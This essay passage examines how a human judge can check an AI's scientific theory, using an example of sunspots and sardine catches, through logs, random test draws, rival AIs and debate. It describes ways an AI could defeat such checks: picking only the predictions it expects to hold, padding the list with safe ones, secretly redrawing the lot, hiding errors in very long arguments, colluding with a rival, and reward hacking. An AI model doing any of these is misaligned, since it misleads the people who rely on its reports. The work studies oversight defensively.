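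Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit research projects for four faults, including this one. For each fault they used 200 projects, half of which had it. They planted some of the faults themselves. The auditor was right 51 per cent of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 per cent when it also had the logs and code. With the logs and code, it caught 67 per cent of the projects in which versions were selected by their test results, compared with 32 per cent from the paper alone.

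This kind of auditor is still unreliable. Even with the logs, it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects as faulty. If only one project in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of the projects it flagged would be faulty. But when a log supports the finding, a person can easily check it by reading the log.

A log cannot show expectations that the theorist never wrote down, and Luo and colleagues warn that their methods may miss misuse that leaves no trace in it. Suppose the AI knows the catch records from its training. Asked for three consequences of its theory, it thinks of three that it already expects to hold and writes down only those. The log then shows three predictions considered, three tested and three successful. An ecologist who trusted it would conclude that the AI had not picked its predictions from a larger set and would go back to a Bayes factor of 1,000, so the log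 would do more harm than having none, even though it is complete and honest.

### A random draw

If the judge draws the tests by lot, it no longer matters which ones the theorist expects to succeed. The AI first writes down all 40 collapses that its theory implies. Only then does the ecologist draw three ports, using dice or a published lottery result. Suppose the theory is false and four of the 40 collapses happened by chance. There are 9,880 ways to choose three ports from 40, and only four of them consist entirely of successes. The theory will therefore pass about once in 2,470 draws, whereas an AI that was free to choose could always have found three successes. (The earlier figure of one in 1,000 is an average over all the numbers of collapses that might have happened by chance.)

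The order of these steps is essential. If the AI makes the draw itself and can secretly repeat it, it can make 2,470 attempts in a moment.

A random draw does not help against hidden accommodation, because a theory built around the records will fit whichever ports are drawn. It is also bad at finding rare mistakes. If the theory is wrong about one of 40 ports, three random checks will miss that port 92.5 per cent of the time.

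The hardest part is making the list, because a theory does not come with a fixed set of consequences, and whoever writes them down can decide how hard the test will be. Suppose the AI lists what its theory implies for each of the 40 ports in each of 100 years. That gives 40 predictions of a collapse and 3,960 of no collapse. If catches in fact collapse in one year out of ten whatever the sun is doing, the theory is false, but three predictions drawn at random will still all succeed about 71 per cent of the time. The AI has made the test easy without changing the theory or listing anything that does not follow from it.

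The judge can limit this kind of padding by defining the list without the theorist's help, for example as every port in a government register, and by drawing separately from the predicted collapses and the predicted quiet years. She can also use the credit rule, which gives almost no credit to safe predictions. These remedies work best when the subject already divides into comparable units, as fisheries do into ports and years. For a theory of why the Roman Empire fell, it is much less clear what a complete list would include. And if the AI has to work out what a vague theory implies for each port, its answers may still come from its own knowledge rather than from the theory.

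### When to let the speaker choose

The judge can sometimes do better than drawing at random. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who has time to check only one of a speaker's two claims. In one example, a worker says that he performed well in both of his previous jobs. The new employer wants to hire him only if this is true, but can interview only one of the two previous employers.

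Suppose he is equally likely to have done well in both jobs, only the first, only the second, or neither. If he decides whom the employer interviews, he will get the job unless he did badly in both. The employer will then be wrong whenever he did well in exactly one, which is half the time. If she instead hears his claim and then tosses a coin to decide whom to interview, she will catch half of these cases and be wrong only a quarter of the time.

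No rule can do better here. When a worker says both jobs went well, the employer can turn him away, which is a mistake if he is telling the truth. If she relies on the first job, she will hire someone who did well only in that one, and likewise for the second. Her chances of being wrong about these three kinds of worker therefore add up to at least 1, however she mixes the options. She would make just as few mistakes in this example by rejecting everyone, so a single check can achieve little.

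Glazer and Rubinstein show that when a listener can check only one of two claims, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. Let d be the proportion of speakers who deserve to succeed. A listener who rejects everyone is wrong with probability d, and one who checks a claim at random is wrong with probability at most (1 − d)/2. The smaller of these is at most 1/3.

Sometimes the listener should let the speaker choose, but set a higher standard. Suppose each of two quantities is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the listener wants to accept only if they add up to at least 1. If she checks one at random, she is wrong a quarter of the time. If she lets the speaker choose which one to show her, and accepts only if it is at least 2/3, she is wrong a sixth of the time, the lowest possible rate. This works because one high value makes a high total likely, even when the speaker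 picked it.

By the same reasoning, an ecologist who wants to know only whether the sunspot theory is roughly right might ask the AI for its most impressive success and set a high standard for it. But Glazer and Rubinstein's listener knows how likely each value was before the speaker said anything, whereas the ecologist doesn't know how surprising a collapse was to someone who had read the records. She therefore can't tell whether it meets her standard.

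A compromise is to let the speaker make a shortlist and have the listener check a random selection from it. In another of their examples, three things each have an even chance of being true, and the listener should accept if at least two are. The speaker names two, and the listener checks one of them at random. She is wrong 3/16 of the time, compared with 4/16 under the best rule without randomness. An AI could likewise name the 20 ports where it thinks its theory applies best, and the ecologist could draw three at random.

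### A rival that picks the tests

A random draw is as likely to pick a safe prediction as a risky one. A rival that knows as much as the theorist can choose the risky ones. Suppose a second AI looks for ports where the sunspot theory implies a collapse but what is known about currents, wars and overfishing makes one unlikely. It finds three, each with a theory-free forecast of 0.05. If catches collapsed at all three, and these results are independent, the Bayes factor is 1 divided by 0.05³, or 8,000. The three safe predictions that the theorist would have offered gave a factor of only 1.17. The ecologist does not need to know much about old fisheries, because the rival does the searching.

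A rival that has already seen the results can mislead the judge in the other direction, by making a true theory look false. Suppose the theory is true but makes each collapse only 98 per cent probable. There is a 55 per cent chance that catches held up at one or more of the 40 ports, and the rival will show her one of those ports. So it is better for the rival to choose among results that neither AI has seen. If that isn't possible, the theorist must be free to show her the other results.

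*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The parties offer information that the judge can verify, so they can keep quiet but can't get away with a lie. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, state the main result, which is that the whole truth comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

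In the sardine example, an AI that wants people to believe the theory shows the ecologist three collapses, and an AI that wants them to reject it shows her the ports where nothing happened. She does not have to know in advance that the theory implied 40 collapses, or work out what the first AI's silence means. Milgrom and Roberts find that a shrewd judge who knows the subject and the parties' interests may not need competition. Competition does not generally make up for a judge's lack of shrewdness or knowledge, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

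Two theorists competing for the same prize may not be opposed in the right way. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two companies, each with a drug that has a 20 per cent chance of being highly effective for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy it only if they think it is more likely than not to be highly effective. Each company can either let patients find out whether its drug works for them or reveal nothing. The table gives the percentage of patients who buy from each company.

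| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25 and 25 | 40 and 20 |
| Company 1 reveals | 20 and 40 | 34 and 34 |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing about its own drug, whatever the other does. Patients therefore learn nothing, even though both companies would sell more if both revealed everything, which they would do if they cooperated. If each company can also publish the facts about its competitor's drug, it has a reason to do so, and patients can learn everything.

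The example suggests that a second AI must be able to test the sunspot theory and must gain when that theory fails, and that it would not be enough for the second AI to propose its own theory of sardine catches and choose the tests for that.

### Debates between AI systems

AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies this idea to supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Each debater is meant to point out the weakest step in the other's argument, so that the judge has to check only that step. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that early theoretical work assumed debaters could solve an extremely hard class of problems and the human judge only comparatively easy ones. It argues that no AI is likely to be that powerful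 in the worst cases, and that the theory should focus on what debaters and judges can learn.

In experiments, debate has helped some judges and not others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models solve programming problems and visual puzzles. A critic then agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the strong model also defended its answers to the judge without a critic.

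Elasky and colleagues tried five pairs of models, and the critic helped in three. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairs also checked less once a critic was involved, and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, it makes sense that a critic can help only if it knows something the judge does not and the judge then checks what it says.

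Debate may also help people give up false beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct. Those who questioned a single AI, which defended either the right or the wrong answer, went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but participants had only two answers to choose from, so 57.6 per cent is not far above guessing. With about 80 or 90 people in each group, chance could also account for the gap between the two groups' final scores.

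The evidence on AI judges is inconsistent. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than human judges after debates about Covid-19 claims, at 78.5 per cent against 70.1.

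In all these experiments, the judge had to decide after hearing arguments. The ecologist can use a rival more simply, by asking it to name three ports and looking up what happened there, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the rival is.

### Rivals that share a blind spot or an interest

The Bayes factor of 8,000 depends on the rival's having really looked for weaknesses. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it did not, because it has the same blind spots as the theorist or is secretly helping it, and that it then picks tests as safe as the theorist's own. Suppose also that the ecologist can't tell safe tests from risky ones. A false theory will pass three safe tests with probability 0.857 and three risky ones with probability 0.000125, so its overall chance of passing is:

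0.1 × 0.857 + 0.9 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.086

The Bayes factor falls from 8,000 to about 12. Harder tests would barely increase it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the rival is useless. If the ecologist could reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the factor would rise to about 115.

Adding more rivals helps only if they make different mistakes. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which each study's error has a separate part and a part shared with other studies that use AI. Averaging many studies shrinks the separate part but not the shared one. If the shared error is typically 1 unit and the separate error 2 units, the typical error of the average falls from about 2.2 units with one study to 1.4 with four, but never below 1. The simulation assumes a shared bias and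 does not measure how large it is in practice.

An obvious precaution is to use rivals from different developers. Carro and colleagues found some support for mixing models when they had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 16.5 per cent of the time and wrong ones 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. However, Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses from 26 AI systems and found no evidence that models from the same company produced more similar hypotheses than models from different ones. They suggest that developers' methods and training data may have largely converged. Two AIs from different developers may therefore overlook the same explanation for a fall in sardine catches.

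A rival may also believe the theory it is supposed to attack. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), AI debaters argue more persuasively for positions they hold. This is useful if their beliefs are true, but if the theorist and the rival both wrongly believe that sunspots affect sardines, the theorist will have the advantage in any argument about it. The study used subjective questions with no agreed answers, so it could not test whether the more persuasive side was right.

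Whether the rival colludes depends on its incentives as well as its ability. The judge should reward it for finding predictions that fail, not for how good she thinks its arguments are. She can also plant false theories whose failures she already knows, and use how often the rival finds those failures to estimate the chance that it is useless. The planted theories should look like the real ones, because a rival that recognised them could do well on them and still protect the theorist's theories.

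Training the two AIs against each other might strengthen their opposition. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training in which an AI supplies the scores. Reward hacking means earning high scores without doing what the scores are meant to measure. But Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge learned to exploit that judge's errors.

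### Arguments too long to check

A failed prediction rarely settles the matter, because the theorist can try to explain it away. Suppose the rival names a port where catches held up, and the AI replies with 200 pages about the port's tax records. It argues that merchants exaggerated their catches and that the harbour master's figures cover only part of the fleet, and concludes that catches there did collapse. One of the many steps is wrong, but the rival may be unable to find the error even if it is sure that the conclusion is false. The ecologist then has to weigh a detailed argument against a bare denial.

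Researchers on debate call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal meant to reduce it, called prover-estimator debate. One AI breaks its argument into smaller claims, and a second AI estimates how likely each claim is to be true, so the second can express doubt without first finding the mistake. Gentzkow and Kamenica avoid the problem by assuming that nobody can drown out other people's information with useless messages. That assumption is unrealistic when an AI can write 200 pages in a minute.

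Before anyone looks up the result, the ecologist can protect herself by agreeing with both AIs on which source to use and what counts as a collapse. If the theorist later objects that the source is unreliable, it may be right, but she can treat the revised theory as a new one and ask the rival to pick new tests for it.

### AI reviewers who rarely say no

Bao and colleagues give reasons not to replace the tests with another AI's rating of the theory. They used AI to generate hypotheses from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked the papers' authors to rate the hypotheses. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. They then gave three AI judges the same instructions and 1-to-9 scale.

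The AI judges' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, so they provide little warning about a bad theory. When the researchers encouraged the judges to use extreme scores, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary, rose by only 0.33 points. No AI judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any question, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

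The scientists' ratings are also an imperfect guide to the truth, because the scientists favoured hypotheses that resembled their own and most of the ideas have not yet been tested. Bao and colleagues trained a smaller model on these ratings. Given two biological hypotheses, it identified the one a scientist had rated more probable 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This makes it a more discriminating reviewer, but it has learned what scientists find believable, which is a poor guide to a theory that is meant to surprise them.

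The same study found that every AI system proposed null hypotheses (that something has no effect) less often than the human authors did. But a rival to the sunspot theory has to consider the possibility that sunspots have no effect on sardines. Since the rival may not propose this unprompted, the ecologist should tell it to assume there is no effect and to name the ports where, on that assumption, the sunspot theory is most likely to be wrong.
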